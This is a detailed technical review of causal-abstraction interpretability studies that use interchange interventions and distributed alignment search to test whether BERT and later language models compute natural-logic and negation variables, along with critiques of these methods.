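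The control mattered more for single words. Probes for nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs were almost perfectly accurate everywhere except above the special markers, but their selectivity was high only in the last few layers. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the early layers preserve the identity of each word, so a probe can memorize the label for each pair. For quantifiers and negation, selectivity was close to zero everywhere. This does not mean that BERT lacks the information, because there are so few pairs of these words that the control probe could memorize them too.

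They also used integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each vector contributes to an output. As one would expect, when the premise and hypothesis differed in just one slot, the vectors in that slot contributed more than those in a slot where the words matched. But the method measures only the size of a contribution, so it cannot show whether a vector carries an adjective, a relation between phrases or something else.

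The researchers acknowledge in a later Stanford AI Lab blog post, *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, that swaps can miss a variable if they test the wrong locations. The 5.5% for the subject noun is therefore weak evidence that BERT does not compute this relation.

### How much of the structure BERT was taught

These results are hard to interpret mainly because BERT was also trained on millions of words and phrases labeled with the relations that natural logic assigns to them. These included the relation between object noun phrases, the variable with the largest clique. When Geiger and colleagues removed these short examples, BERT's test accuracy fell from 88.50% to 54.51%, which is lower than the accuracy from counting negative words. Sentence labels alone therefore did not teach BERT to solve the task.

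Geiger and colleagues supplied these labels to make the task fair by their 2019 definition, because labels for whole sentences do not fully determine the functions in the tree.

This is a good reason to provide the labels when testing whether a network can learn the task, but providing them makes the swaps less informative about what a network discovers on its own. The labels are not peculiar to natural logic, since "happy baker" entails "baker" under any correct theory of meaning. But natural logic determined which phrases to compare, and the labels trained BERT to learn the relation between them. A theory that works out the meaning of each sentence separately would not need these relations as intermediate steps.

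The short examples trained BERT to output the relation between two phrases with the rest of the sentence hidden. The training did not require it to compute the same relation in the fourth layer when reading a whole sentence, or to use that relation to reach the final answer. BERT could have learned separate methods for phrases and sentences. Reusing the relation was probably easier, since both kinds of example trained the same weights, and the swaps are evidence that BERT did reuse it for at least some sentences.

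The labels also do not explain which variables did best. BERT received the same kind of labels for subject and object noun phrases, yet the clique was 6.7% for subjects and 38.3% for objects. Negation had the second-largest clique, 21.4%, although the short examples did not label pairs of negations. However, passing the test for negation takes less computation. There are only four combinations of "not" and its absence in the two sentences, so a location can pass just by recording which words are present.

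Geiger and colleagues did not run the swaps on the BERT trained without phrase labels, although its 54.51% accuracy would have left enough correct answers to sample 1,000 examples. Cliques of similar size in that network would suggest that BERT finds some of the structure without being taught the relations, while much smaller cliques would suggest that the phrase labels produced the structure. The network's lower accuracy would complicate the comparison.

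The 2020 study is narrower but has less of this problem, because BERT learned MoNLI from labels for whole sentences and was not separately trained on the relation between "elm" and "tree".

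## Training networks to follow the theory, and searching for it in subspaces

The partial matches of 2020 and 2021 could mean either that BERT followed natural logic only in part, or that the swaps missed places where it stored the variables. In 2022 the Stanford group tried training BERT to follow the theory. In 2023 the group looked for the variables in parts of vectors instead of whole vectors.

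### Training on the results of swaps

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, turned the swap test into a training method, which they called interchange intervention training. Besides training on the correct labels, the method adjusts the network's weights to bring the output after a swap closer to the output that the high-level model predicts. With the same symbols as before, the quantity to minimize is

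Σ Loss(H[V ← V(s)](b), N[L ← L(s)](b))

where the sum runs over pairs of a base *b* and a source *s*. The loss is cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives the predicted label a low probability. A swap involves two runs of the network, so the layers below the swap receive two corrections, one from each run.

No term in this sum can be negative, so if the total is zero, every term is zero. Every swap then gives the predicted output, and the high-level model is an abstraction of the network. A network can also pass every test while the total is still above zero, because it only has to rank the predicted label first.

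Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a tiny network that computes whether two inputs, *p* and *q*, are both true. Each input is 1 if true and 0 if false. The first hidden unit is 0.45*p* + 0.05*q* and the second is 0.05*p* + 0.5*q*. The network outputs "true" if the two units add up to more than 1, which happens only when both inputs are true.

The hypothesis is that the first unit stores *p* and the second stores *q*. In one swap, only *q* is true in the base and only *p* is true in the source. Copying the first unit's value from the source into the base should give "true", since *p* and *q* are now both true. But the units add up to 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95, so the network outputs "false". Six of the 32 possible swaps fail, so the IIA is 81.25% even though the network never makes a mistake on its task. After a single training step raises the weights slightly, all 32 swaps succeed.

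### One variable of natural logic, imposed on BERT

For MQNLI, Geiger and colleagues imposed a single variable from the natural logic model. It is the relation between the two verb phrases, with their adverbs and quantified objects but without negation, and it is the only variable that the main results of 2021 omit. In one of their examples, the premise is "Every baker happily eats some stale bread" and the hypothesis is "Some angry baker does not eat some bread". The variable's value is forward entailment, because anyone who happily eats some stale bread eats some bread. The natural logic model combines this value with the subjects and the negation to get the label, contradiction.

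They trained BERT to store the relation in the vector above the premise's verb, and tried this in six layers. They drew 50,000 base examples with 20 sources each, and tried to ensure that half of the swaps would change the label. This avoids a weakness of the 2021 test, in which many swaps were not supposed to change anything.

When the relation was in layer 6 or later, accuracy and IIA were both close to 100% on new sentences from the hardest fair split. Accuracy was lower when the relation was in the first few layers, presumably because the vector above the verb did not yet contain enough information from the other words.

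Geiger and colleagues compared this with two other ways of teaching BERT the same piece of theory. In data augmentation, they exchanged the verb phrases themselves between two examples and used the high-level model to label the new sentences. This gave perfect accuracy but a very low IIA. In multi-task training, they trained a small classifier to predict the relation from the chosen vector and used its errors to adjust BERT's weights as well. Multi-task training worked best when combined with the swaps.

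The low IIA after data augmentation is only limited evidence that BERT does not compute the relation. Geiger and colleagues measured IIA at the vector above the premise's verb, and data augmentation does not train BERT to store the relation there. BERT may have computed it somewhere else. The comparison does confirm that two networks can perform equally well on MQNLI while differing internally.

Unlike the 2021 study, the 2022 study trained BERT only on complete sentences, without separately labeled words and phrases, but the swaps indirectly supply some of the same information because each predicted label depends on the relation in the source. The result shows that BERT can store this relation in one place and use it as natural logic requires, but it is not evidence that BERT would do so without being taught.

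The paper also found that training on swaps improved generalization in a task with images of handwritten digits, where one digit indicates which of three others to name. On new combinations, ordinary training scored 0%, data augmentation 90.9% and training on swaps 93.9%. The last figure depended on swaps between different positions in the image, which taught the network to treat a digit the same way wherever it appears. Without those swaps, accuracy was 0.09%.

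### Learning where to look

In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) did not change the network's weights but made the search more flexible. Earlier swaps replaced whole vectors or groups of neurons, so they could not isolate a variable that shares its neurons with others, as in the small network with the rotated inputs. Their method, distributed alignment search, learns a rotation that separates the variable from the others.

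A rotation describes the same vector with a different set of perpendicular axes. A swap now has three steps:

1. Rotate the base's vector and the source's vector with the same matrix *R*.
2. Replace *k* of the base's rotated coordinates with the source's.
3. Rotate the result back and let the remaining layers compute as usual.

The *k* coordinates describe a subspace, and the swap leaves everything outside it unchanged. The training objective is the same as in 2022, but training changes only *R*. Learning one rotation for MoNLI took about 18 minutes. By the paper's estimate, trying every choice of 32 coordinates out of 768 would take about 10⁵⁸ seconds.

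Geiger and colleagues took a BERT model trained for NLI on MNLI and fine-tuned it on MoNLI until it scored 100% on both the training and test examples. They searched only the vector for the [CLS] token at the start of the input, because a rotation covering all the tokens would be too large to learn. They tried three layers and subspaces of 64, 128 and 256 dimensions.

The table shows the highest IIA in each layer, in percent, for four hypotheses about what a subspace stores.

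| Hypothesis | Layer 7 | Layer 9 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the relation between the nouns, with "not" in a separate subspace | 67 | 100 | 92 |
| the relation between the nouns | 91 | 100 | 100 |
| which noun one of the sentences contains | 89 | 96 | 93 |
| which noun it contains, inside the subspace for the relation | not tested | 98 | not tested |

The first hypothesis corresponds to INFER, the 2020 algorithm, with an added variable for whether "not" is present. In layer 9, 256 coordinates encode the relation and another 256 encode the negation. For the relation alone, a location that BERT does not use, or one that holds only the final label, would score about 50%. So 100% is a strong result, and on its own it would suggest that BERT carries out INFER exactly.

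The last row suggests a different interpretation. Geiger and colleagues kept the rotation that isolated the relation and learned a second rotation inside that subspace. Half of the subspace's coordinates were enough to change one noun at a time, with an IIA of 98%. They conclude that the subspace holds a "data structure" containing the two nouns rather than the relation between them. In a simpler task about whether pairs of objects match, the same test found no such division.

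### Whether this revises the 2020 result

The new match is far more complete than the old one, since the four cliques of 2020 together covered only about 9% of MoNLI. But it also weakens the natural reading of those cliques, that BERT computes the relation between the nouns early and passes on only that relation. As with the noun phrases in MQNLI, a vector that carries both nouns passes the same test. BERT must still compare the nouns at some point, but the swaps may have located the inputs to that comparison rather than its result.

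Part of INFER is still supported after this correction. Information about the nouns and information about "not" occupy separate subspaces, and the later layers combine them as the algorithm predicts. But the claim that *lexrel* exists as a variable independent of the particular words has lost support.

The 2023 experiment did not retest the vector that produced the cliques. It also used a different BERT, and the older one may have stored the nouns or their relation differently.

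There are also reasons for caution about the figures:

- The published IIA values are for the data that trained the rotation, and each is the best of three runs. The paper mentions separate evaluation data but gives no results for it.
- Geiger and colleagues report sampling 10,000 examples from MoNLI, which has only 2,678, so the sample must contain repeats. They do not say whether the test set had new nouns, as it did in 2020.
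- The baseline without a learned rotation has the same nine values as the baseline for a completely different network and task. This is probably a copying error, and it leaves the size of the improvement over a simple search unknown.

The noun test is also limited. To keep the labels clear, Geiger and colleagues replaced a noun only with one that was broader or narrower than the other noun in the pair. A subspace that recorded how general each noun is, without identifying it, might therefore also pass. Whether it recorded the nouns' identity or their generality, the subspace would describe each noun separately.

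### Any algorithm in any network

A search trained to find a theory's variables in a network can produce the expected result even when the network doesn't compute them. Geiger and colleagues tested for this by running the search on untrained networks with random weights. In small networks, IIA stayed at chance. It rose when the hidden layer was much larger than the input, because the search had more random structure to exploit.

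Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examined what happens when the search is not limited to rotations. They allowed any reversible map from a layer's vector to a new set of coordinates, and proved that every algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of every network that solves the task. The proof has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as sentences are.
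- Each layer gives different inputs different vectors, so no information about the input is lost.
- At each layer, every possible output has some vector that produces it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the proof works because each input produces a different vector, so a sufficiently flexible map can identify the input from its vector and look up the values that the algorithm's variables should have. After a swap, the map can send the new combination of values to a vector from which the network produces the required output. Because the map carries out the algorithm, the network need not contain any of the intermediate steps. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting.

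Their experiments go further than the theorem, because some of the networks could not do the task at all. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, and tested indirect object identification. Given a text like "Ann and Bob went out. Bob gave a drink to", the language model should continue with "Ann". The high-level model has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names.

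Sutter and colleagues used a reversible neural network as the map. With eight layers, it reached an IIA of nearly 100% on a Pythia model with 410 million parameters at every stage of training, including at the start, when the weights were random. The model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps. The method also matched the algorithm to models with 31 million and 70 million parameters, which never learned the task. In a small network for comparing pairs of objects, flexible maps reached more than 80% when the network's weights were random.

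Linear maps, which distributed alignment search uses, gave more sensible results. On the largest Pythia model, their IIA rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy and approached 100% only at the end of training. Their IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may learn part of the task.

The flexible maps also failed in one case where the theorem predicts success. In the small network, an algorithm that copies the first input scored about 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues think that their map was still too small. So a researcher cannot always find an arbitrary theory in a network in practice, but a high IIA from an unrestricted map is still almost no evidence for the theory.

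### Directions that work only when someone swaps them

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) raised a problem that affects even a linear search for a single direction. The paper's smallest example is a network that copies its input *x*. The network's three hidden units hold *x*, 0 and *x*, and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit doesn't affect the output, and the second could but is always 0.

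Suppose the base is 1 and the source is 5, and the swap uses the direction that points equally along the first two units. The base's hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, which is the source's value. In normal operation, *x* reaches the output only through the third unit, which the swap leaves unchanged. The swap produces the source's value by using the variation in the first unit to activate the second, so it can appear to have found where the network stores *x*.

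Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2, again with the task about the two names. Each layer of GPT-2 has a block, called an MLP, that expands a token's vector to 3,072 numbers and compresses the result to 768. The compression discards at least 2,304 dimensions, so changes in those dimensions don't affect the block's output.

They used distributed alignment search to find two directions for the order of the names, one in the MLP of layer 8 and one in the vector that this layer passes to the next. The table shows how much each swap reduced GPT-2's preference for the correct name over the other one, and how often it changed the prediction. A reduction of more than 100% means the preference reverses on average.

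| Part swapped | Reduction in preference (%) | Predictions changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| whole MLP vector | −8 | 0.0 |
| learned direction in the MLP | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| the same, without its ineffective part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| learned direction in the layer's output | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| the same, without its ineffective part | 127.5 | 63.1 |

Swapping one direction in the MLP had a larger effect than swapping the whole MLP vector. The whole-vector swap slightly strengthened the preference for the correct name. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that the compression discards, most of the direction's effect disappeared. They conclude that the search had created a path for the information instead of finding one that GPT-2 uses. The direction in the layer's output passed the same check, and they accept it as a faithful representation.

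Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that such directions reveal real facts about how networks represent information, since a network's vectors will usually vary in some directions that later layers ignore. They also argue that the check would reject sound directions, such as the third unit of the copying network. After they removed the ineffective part of that direction, the swap from 5 into 1 gave an output of 1.8, only 20% of the full effect.

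This example does not support Wu and colleagues' argument, because they left the remaining direction shorter than unit length, which weakens the swap. Makelov and colleagues swap the whole component along that direction, which gives an output of 5, the full effect. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling the direction would make the discrepancy larger, but here rescaling removes it. The misleading direction also passes the rescaled check, because the copying network has only one output and therefore only one direction that matters. So this network cannot show whether the check works.

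Wu and colleagues make a stronger objection to the GPT-2 evidence. The direction in the MLP changed only 4.2% of predictions, which they would count as a failure to find anything. Their own search found directions that changed about 4% of predictions in the MLP and 70% in the layer's output, and they had seen about 85% in a task about prices. They add that a reduced preference may not change behavior. For example, if the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference falls by half but the answer stays the same.

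Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several parts of a network often contribute to one decision, so a part that supplies half the signal matters even if it cannot change the answer alone. This is a reasonable argument for measuring preferences, but using IIA would have prevented the mistaken conclusion in this case.

The two groups disagree more about the word "illusion" than about practice. Both accept the direction in the layer's output. Geiger is an author of both the reply and the 2024 conference version of the paper that the reply criticizes. The dispute is somewhat reassuring for MoNLI, because the 2023 search used the vectors that BERT passes from layer to layer, where Makelov and colleagues expect misleading directions to be less common.

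### Restricting and testing the search

The simplest defense against the theorem is to allow only linear maps. This assumes that networks store information in linear subspaces, which is a common view but has known exceptions. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to believe that the network stores the variable this way. Otherwise, they see no principled way to decide how complex a map to accept for a higher IIA. Their own results seem to favor linear maps, but they say they cannot justify this formally.

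Testing on new inputs also helps if they leave out what a map could have memorized in training. The flexible maps for Pythia worked on new sentences with familiar names, but IIA was low when Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing. A map that captured the order of the names should have worked with any names, so the low IIA suggests that the map had memorized particular ones.

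A comparable test for MoNLI would learn the rotation on some nouns and evaluate it on others, as the 2020 study did for behavior. The 2023 results do not include such a test. If a rotation learned on elms and trees also worked on pugs and dogs, that would be much better evidence for a general mechanism than a score of 100% on the rotation's own training data.

Wu and colleagues make a related criticism of another experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues learned a separate direction for each pair of facts. A direction trained to turn one known answer into another may only implement a trivial algorithm that returns the source's answer. Wu and colleagues recommend training on many examples, testing on separate ones, and checking that the high-level model describes a less trivial algorithm.

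Geiger and colleagues changed the interpretation of MoNLI by comparing rival models. The relation between the nouns had a perfect IIA, so that score alone could not reveal the problem. They found it only when they tested whether the same subspace would also pass as a representation of the individual nouns.

### Finding the inputs on which a theory holds

The cliques of 2020 and 2021 were sets of examples that followed the theory, but researchers had no systematic way to find out what distinguished these examples from the others. Li, Tan and colleagues, including senior authors Icard and Geiger, developed a method for this in *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026). They keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly, find a candidate alignment, and connect the inputs in a graph, as in the 2020 search. They then look for large sets in which at least 98% of the pairs are connected, so that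 a single failed swap no longer excludes an example, and train a classifier to predict which set a new input belongs to.

In Li and colleagues' first test, a small GPT-2 learned to compute "(A and B) or C" with 99.7% accuracy. When they treated the final answer as the variable, one location had an IIA of 78%. The method divided the inputs according to whether "A and B" was true, which suggested that the location held only C. The IIA is consistent with this, since a location that holds only C would score about 81% if A, B and C were each true half the time. They then treated "A and B" as a variable and repeated the procedure, which separated A from B.

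However, only one of the two initial sets provides real evidence. When "A and B" is true, the final answer is always true, so swaps among those inputs should never change the output and would succeed even at a location the network does not use. The method does not require any swap in a set to change the output, whereas the 2020 and 2021 searches had at least a minimal requirement of this kind.

This matters more in an experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, where the variable is the language spoken in a city. Overall IIA was 14.3%, but it was about 98% within a set of English-speaking cities and within a set of Spanish-speaking ones. Li and colleagues conclude that the subspace separates a few major languages but does not represent language in general. However, a subspace with no effect would produce a similar pattern, because swaps between cities that share a language should not change the answer.

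An experiment with Gemma-2-2B is more convincing. Each prompt lists ten events, such as a person filling a cup with beer, and then asks about one of them. The hypothesis is that the model finds the answer by the event's position in the list. Only 24% of pairs were interchangeable, and according to the method, the hypothesis holds mainly for the first three events and the last. Selecting inputs by position gave an IIA of 90%, and a classifier that used the model's internal features raised this to 98%. Swaps between different positions should change the answer, so a location the model doesn't use could not have produced these results.

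Li and colleagues did not apply the method to MoNLI or MQNLI. The method also requires a starting hypothesis, and they mostly tested hypotheses with a single variable. Natural logic has many interacting variables, and they expect large sets to be harder to find in such cases.

IIA can also miss errors for reasons unrelated to averaging. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) compared more than thirty measures on ten systems with known explanations, including a logic circuit, a computer processor and a transformer compiled from a short program. It also introduced six small tests, each with a valid explanation and a subtly invalid one. IIA told them apart in only two tests. IIA compares only final outputs, so it can miss errors in intermediate variables, and it never disturbs the parts of a system that an explanation leaves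 out.

Their alternative, the Causal Abstraction Error, also intervenes on those omitted parts to check that they make no difference. It detected all six invalid explanations, and about 30 interventions were enough for most of the systems they examined. Detecting an explanation that fails only on rare inputs takes more interventions, roughly in inverse proportion to how often it fails. But the measure evaluates a map the researcher has already chosen, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently complicated map could still pass.

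## Natural logic and negation in later models

The Stanford group fine-tuned its BERT models on MoNLI or MQNLI before examining their internals. Other groups have since asked how well natural logic describes networks trained on ordinary NLI data, or with no NLI training. Researchers at the University of Manchester and the Swiss institute Idiap stayed closest to the theory by studying monotonicity itself. Most of the later work on larger models deals only with negation.

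### Monotonicity and word relations as causes

Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Transformer-Based NLI Models*, used problems in which the premise and hypothesis share a context and differ in one phrase. For example, the context "I do not have any ..." might take "sugar" in the premise and "brown sugar" in the hypothesis. Two features then determine the correct label: whether the context is upward or downward monotone, and how the two phrases are related. Their causal diagram has two main paths:

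- context → monotonicity → correct label → prediction
- word pair → relation → correct label → prediction

The diagram also includes unwanted shortcuts. The wording of the context or of the word pair may affect the prediction directly, for instance if a word often appeared with one label in training. Monotonicity may also have a direct effect, as when a model rejects every inference in a downward context.

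The Stanford group would have looked for monotonicity and the relation in the network's vectors. Rozanova and colleagues instead changed the text and recorded whether the prediction changed. For a set *I* of examples *n*, each paired with an edited version *n′*, the effect is

(1/|I|) Σ CP(n, n′)

where *CP* is 1 if the two predictions differ and 0 if they are the same. In two of their four sets, the edit reverses the correct label, so the ideal score is 100%. One such edit replaces the context of "You can't live without fruit" and "You can't live without strawberries" to give "All fruit study English" and "All strawberries study English". The first context is upward monotone, because its two reversals cancel, and the second is downward monotone. The second pair is therefore an entailment, although the sentences make little sense.

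In the other two sets, the edit changes the wording but not the label, so the ideal score is 0%. For example, "There are no students yet" entails "There are no first-year students yet", just as "There are no people yet" entails "There are no women yet". Each set has between 14,270 and 25,960 edits.

The table shows the percentage of predictions that changed. HELP is a training set of monotonicity inferences, and BART and InfoBERT are language models from the same period as RoBERTa.

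| Model and training data | Context edit, label reverses | Context edit, label stays | Word edit, label reverses | Word edit, label stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI | 46.8 | 41.2 | 35.0 | 34.1 |
| BERT, SNLI and HELP | 48.5 | 40.6 | 36.1 | 33.2 |
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 8.1 | 10.7 | 61.3 | 34.3 |
| RoBERTa, MNLI and HELP | 82.8 | 16.3 | 75.4 | 27.6 |
| BART, MNLI | 13.0 | 13.6 | 61.8 | 34.2 |
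| BART, MNLI and HELP | 79.1 | 18.9 | 76.6 | 26.8 |
| RoBERTa, four NLI datasets | 9.3 | 9.3 | 68.2 | 29.4 |
| InfoBERT, three NLI datasets | 17.6 | 12.7 | 67.4 | 29.1 |

RoBERTa trained on MNLI responded to the words but hardly to the context. Rozanova and colleagues see this as support for earlier findings that the model treats contexts as upward monotone and ignores negation markers. BERT had made the same error on MoNLI before fine-tuning. More ordinary NLI data did not help, and RoBERTa still scored 9.3% after training on four datasets. Training with HELP raised the score to 82.8%, but RoBERTa's accuracy on SNLI fell from 93.1% to 73.8%.

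Training on HELP also made RoBERTa and BART better at distinguishing relevant word changes from irrelevant ones. This was unexpected, because probes had found slightly less information about word relations in RoBERTa after the same training.

The gap between the two columns is more informative than either score alone. For BERT the gap is small because its predictions changed often, whether or not they should have. A model that always gave the same answer would score a perfect 0% on the edits that should make no difference, and RoBERTa seems robust to context edits mostly because it ignores context. The scores also count changes rather than correct answers. With two labels, a model that changes its prediction whenever the label changes could be right both before and after the edit, or wrong both times.

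### Erasing monotonicity from a vector

A year earlier, Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023), in *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, had intervened inside several of the same models. They used amnesic probing, a method that erases a feature from a vector and checks whether the network still performs its task:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the feature.
2. Remove from the vector the directions that the probe uses.
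3. Repeat until new probes do no better than guessing the most common value.
4. Pass what remains to the network's classifier.

They applied this to the last layer's vector for the front marker, which is the classifier's only input. The table gives the results for RoBERTa after training on MNLI and HELP, when it had 79.8% accuracy on the inference task before anything was removed.

| Feature removed | Probe accuracy before (%) | Probe accuracy after (%) | Change in task accuracy (points) |
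|---|---|---|---|
| relation between the phrases | 80.6 | 40.2 | +0.1 |
| monotonicity of the context | 87.7 | 41.4 | −0.1 |
| relation and monotonicity together | 64.5 | 20.5 | +0.3 |
| correct label | 78.1 | 40.6 | −1.6 |

The usual reasoning of amnesic probing implies that RoBERTa does not depend on monotonicity or the relation. But it also implies that RoBERTa can predict the label without information about the label, so Rozanova and colleagues conclude that the method is unreliable here. They suspect that it removes too few directions from a very large vector, which may encode the same information several times. For a second version of RoBERTa, however, removing the label lowered the score by 16.5 points.

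Another explanation is that the classifier can use information that the linear probes miss. RoBERTa's standard classifier has a nonlinear hidden layer, so it may use information that the procedure leaves in the vectors. Rozanova and colleagues describe the classifier as linear, but a linear classifier is itself a linear probe for the label, and it could hardly stay at 78% on vectors from which other linear probes recover the label only 41% of the time.

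Rozanova and colleagues also tried the reverse, which they call mnestic probing, by keeping only the directions the probes had found and discarding the rest. Accuracy rose steeply with the first few directions for the label, for the combination of relation and monotonicity, and for the relation alone. The directions for monotonicity did little better than random ones. However, random directions are an erratic baseline, since as few as three sometimes restored full accuracy.

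The result for monotonicity may also be weak because they looked at the last layer. By that layer, a network that follows natural logic could already have combined monotonicity with the word relation, and would then need only the label. The Stanford swaps of 2020 and 2021 worked best much earlier, in BERT's third and fourth layers.

### Quantifiers in syllogisms

Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, studied quantified inference in GPT-2 Medium, a next-token predictor with no NLI training. Their main prompt has the form "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", and they counted an answer as correct if the model ranked C above B. This inference is simple in natural logic because "all", like "every", is upward monotone in its predicate, so one can replace B with the broader term C.

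GPT-2 reached the answer differently. Kim and colleagues traced it to a circuit of attention heads, the components in each layer that move information between tokens. Some early heads repeat the pattern of the first premise, which favors the wrong answer, B. Other heads detect that B occurs in both premises, and a head in layer 11 then lowers B's score. Later heads carry C to the end of the prompt. Kim and colleagues describe this as error correction and contrast it with applying abstract rules of inference.

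The researchers tested the circuit by replacing the outputs of attention heads with averages. On prompts with letters, performance fell when they replaced the outputs of the circuit's heads, and recovered fully when they left only the circuit intact. With real words, the circuit was still necessary, but it was not sufficient when the premises were false, as in "All people are blond". They suggest that other heads contribute world knowledge.

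The mechanism covers only a small part of quantified inference. Kim and colleagues tested all 15 syllogisms that are valid without extra assumptions. GPT-2 scored between 67% and 84% on four of the five affirmative forms and 43% on the fifth. On the ten forms with "no" or "not", it scored between 4% and 59%, and the circuit was not sufficient for any of them.

Negation may not be the only cause. In the three forms with the lowest scores, the shared term comes last in both premises, so a tendency to repeat earlier wording would favor the wrong answer.

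The 15 forms also don't allow a comparison between valid and invalid arguments of the same shape, which would show whether GPT-2 uses the meaning of the quantifier. For example, "Some A are B. Some B are C" does not imply that some A are C, but a circuit that suppresses the repeated term might still produce C.

*Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) uses a more direct swap for sentences with "all". It replaces the vector at "nice" in "All blue things are nice" with the vector at "great" from "All green things are great". The model is then asked whether all blue things are great. A "yes" would suggest that the model reads the property from that position, but it would reveal little about how the model processes "all".

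### The Polarity Composition Hypothesis

Doan and colleagues returned to explicit high-level models in November 2026. They hypothesized that a model handles simple events such as "Emma visited PlaceA" in two steps. The model first checks whether an assumption describes the same event as the claim. If it does, the model compares their polarities, meaning whether each affirms or denies the event.

Let *z* be the content of an event (its subject, verb and object) and let *p* be its polarity, which is +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negative one. The subscript *i* marks an assumption and *c* marks the claim. The variables are:

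- event match: m_i = 1 if z_i = z_c, and 0 otherwise
- relative polarity: ρ_i = p_i × p_c
- contribution of the assumption: r_i = m_i × ρ_i

If the contributions sum to +1, the claim must be true; if they sum to −1, it must be false; and if they sum to 0, the assumptions do not settle it. An unrelated event has a match of 0, so multiplying by the match removes its polarity from the sum. At most one assumption may match the claim.

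Suppose the claim is "Emma visited PlaceA", so *p_c* is +1.

| Assumption | m_i | p_i | ρ_i | r_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emma did not visit PlaceA | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Luke opened ObjectB | 0 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Mia did not reach PlaceC | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The total is −1, so the claim must be false. If the claim were "Emma did not visit PlaceA", the first product would be (−1) × (−1) = +1 and the claim would have to be true. If the first assumption were about PlaceB, the total would be 0.

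Doan and colleagues use natural logic "as motivation, not as an implementation", and they leave out monotonicity. In their hypothesis, two sentences about the same event are equivalent or negations of each other, and sentences about different events are independent. These are the only three natural logic relations that "not" leaves unchanged, so the task does not test the reversal that MoNLI tests. The hypothesis also gives the wrong answer for some quantified subjects. For example, "No one visited PlaceA" contradicts "John visited PlaceA", but because their contents differ, the hypothesis predicts that nothing follows.

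### Three behavioral tests

Before looking inside any model, Doan and colleagues checked whether its answers fit the hypothesis. They tested seven open-weight models without giving them examples, and three scored above 85% on every test. They chose two of these, Qwen3-8B and Microsoft's Phi-4 Mini Instruct, for the internal analysis.

| Test | Qwen3-8B (%) | Phi-4 Mini (%) |
|---|---|---|
| one assumption that matches the claim | 100.0 | 93.3 |
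| one assumption that does not match | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| one match among three assumptions | 98.9 | 89.4 |

In the third test, they also added or removed "did not" in one assumption at a time. Changing the matching assumption this way shifted Qwen's preference between "true" and "false" 37 times as much as changing an unrelated one, and Phi's 15 times as much.

The other four models did much worse on assumptions that did not match. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B answered "true" to nearly everything. The internal results therefore describe models chosen because they behaved as the hypothesis predicts. Other models of similar size may work differently.

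### Controls for each variable

Doan and colleagues kept the models' weights fixed and used distributed alignment search, the Stanford method that learns which subspace of a vector to swap. For each variable, they learned a 64-dimensional subspace in every second layer, at the last token of the claim and at the token after "Answer:". The events in the test set did not appear in training.

Their main precaution was to test each subspace with several kinds of source, because a single kind cannot identify what the subspace holds. For example, when the assumption matches the claim, the source may differ from the base in the polarity of the claim, of the assumption, or of both. Swapping a subspace that holds claim polarity should reverse the base's answer whenever the claim's polarity differs, and leave it unchanged when only the assumption's does. The table shows what other kinds of subspace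 would do.

| What the subspace holds | Source differs in claim only | Source differs in assumption only | Source differs in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| claim polarity | reverses | stays | reverses |
| assumption polarity | stays | reverses | reverses |
| relative polarity | reverses | reverses | stays |
| nothing the model uses | stays | stays | stays |

Only the first row matches the prediction in all three columns. Each of the others matches it in just one.

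Doan and colleagues report the lowest IIA across these controls, which they call confirmatory IIA. A high average would be much easier to achieve. Their data for claim polarity include two further controls in which the base has no matching event, so its answer should stay "cannot be determined". A subspace that held only relative polarity could pass these two and the first control above. It would then average 60% over the five controls without holding claim polarity at all, but its minimum would be 0%.

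The table shows confirmatory IIA in the best layer for each variable, in percent.

| Variable | Qwen, end of claim | Phi, end of claim | Qwen, answer token | Phi, answer token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| claim polarity | 88.1 | 77.0 | 13.3 | 52.4 |
| assumption polarity | 70.2 | 68.3 | 15.3 | 41.7 |
| relative polarity | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 99.4 |
| event match | 90.7 | 88.4 | 62.9 | 68.9 |

These results are consistent with a computation in stages. The separate polarities are easiest to find at the end of the claim, while relative polarity remains available until the answer. Assumption polarity appears four layers earlier at the end of the assumption than at the end of the claim.

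The scores near 100% for relative polarity are weaker evidence for the hypothesis than the lower scores for the separate polarities. When an event matches, equal polarities always mean "true" and opposite polarities always mean "false". As Doan and colleagues acknowledge, this makes it impossible to distinguish a subspace for relative polarity from one that holds the model's decision. For the separate polarities, the controls rule out the possibility that the subspace holds the decision.

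Doan and colleagues also tested whether the models need each subspace by replacing its contents with those from random examples. At the end of the claim, this lowered accuracy by 36 to 60 percentage points more than the same replacement in a random subspace of equal size. So the models depend on these subspaces, although this test does not show which variable each one holds.

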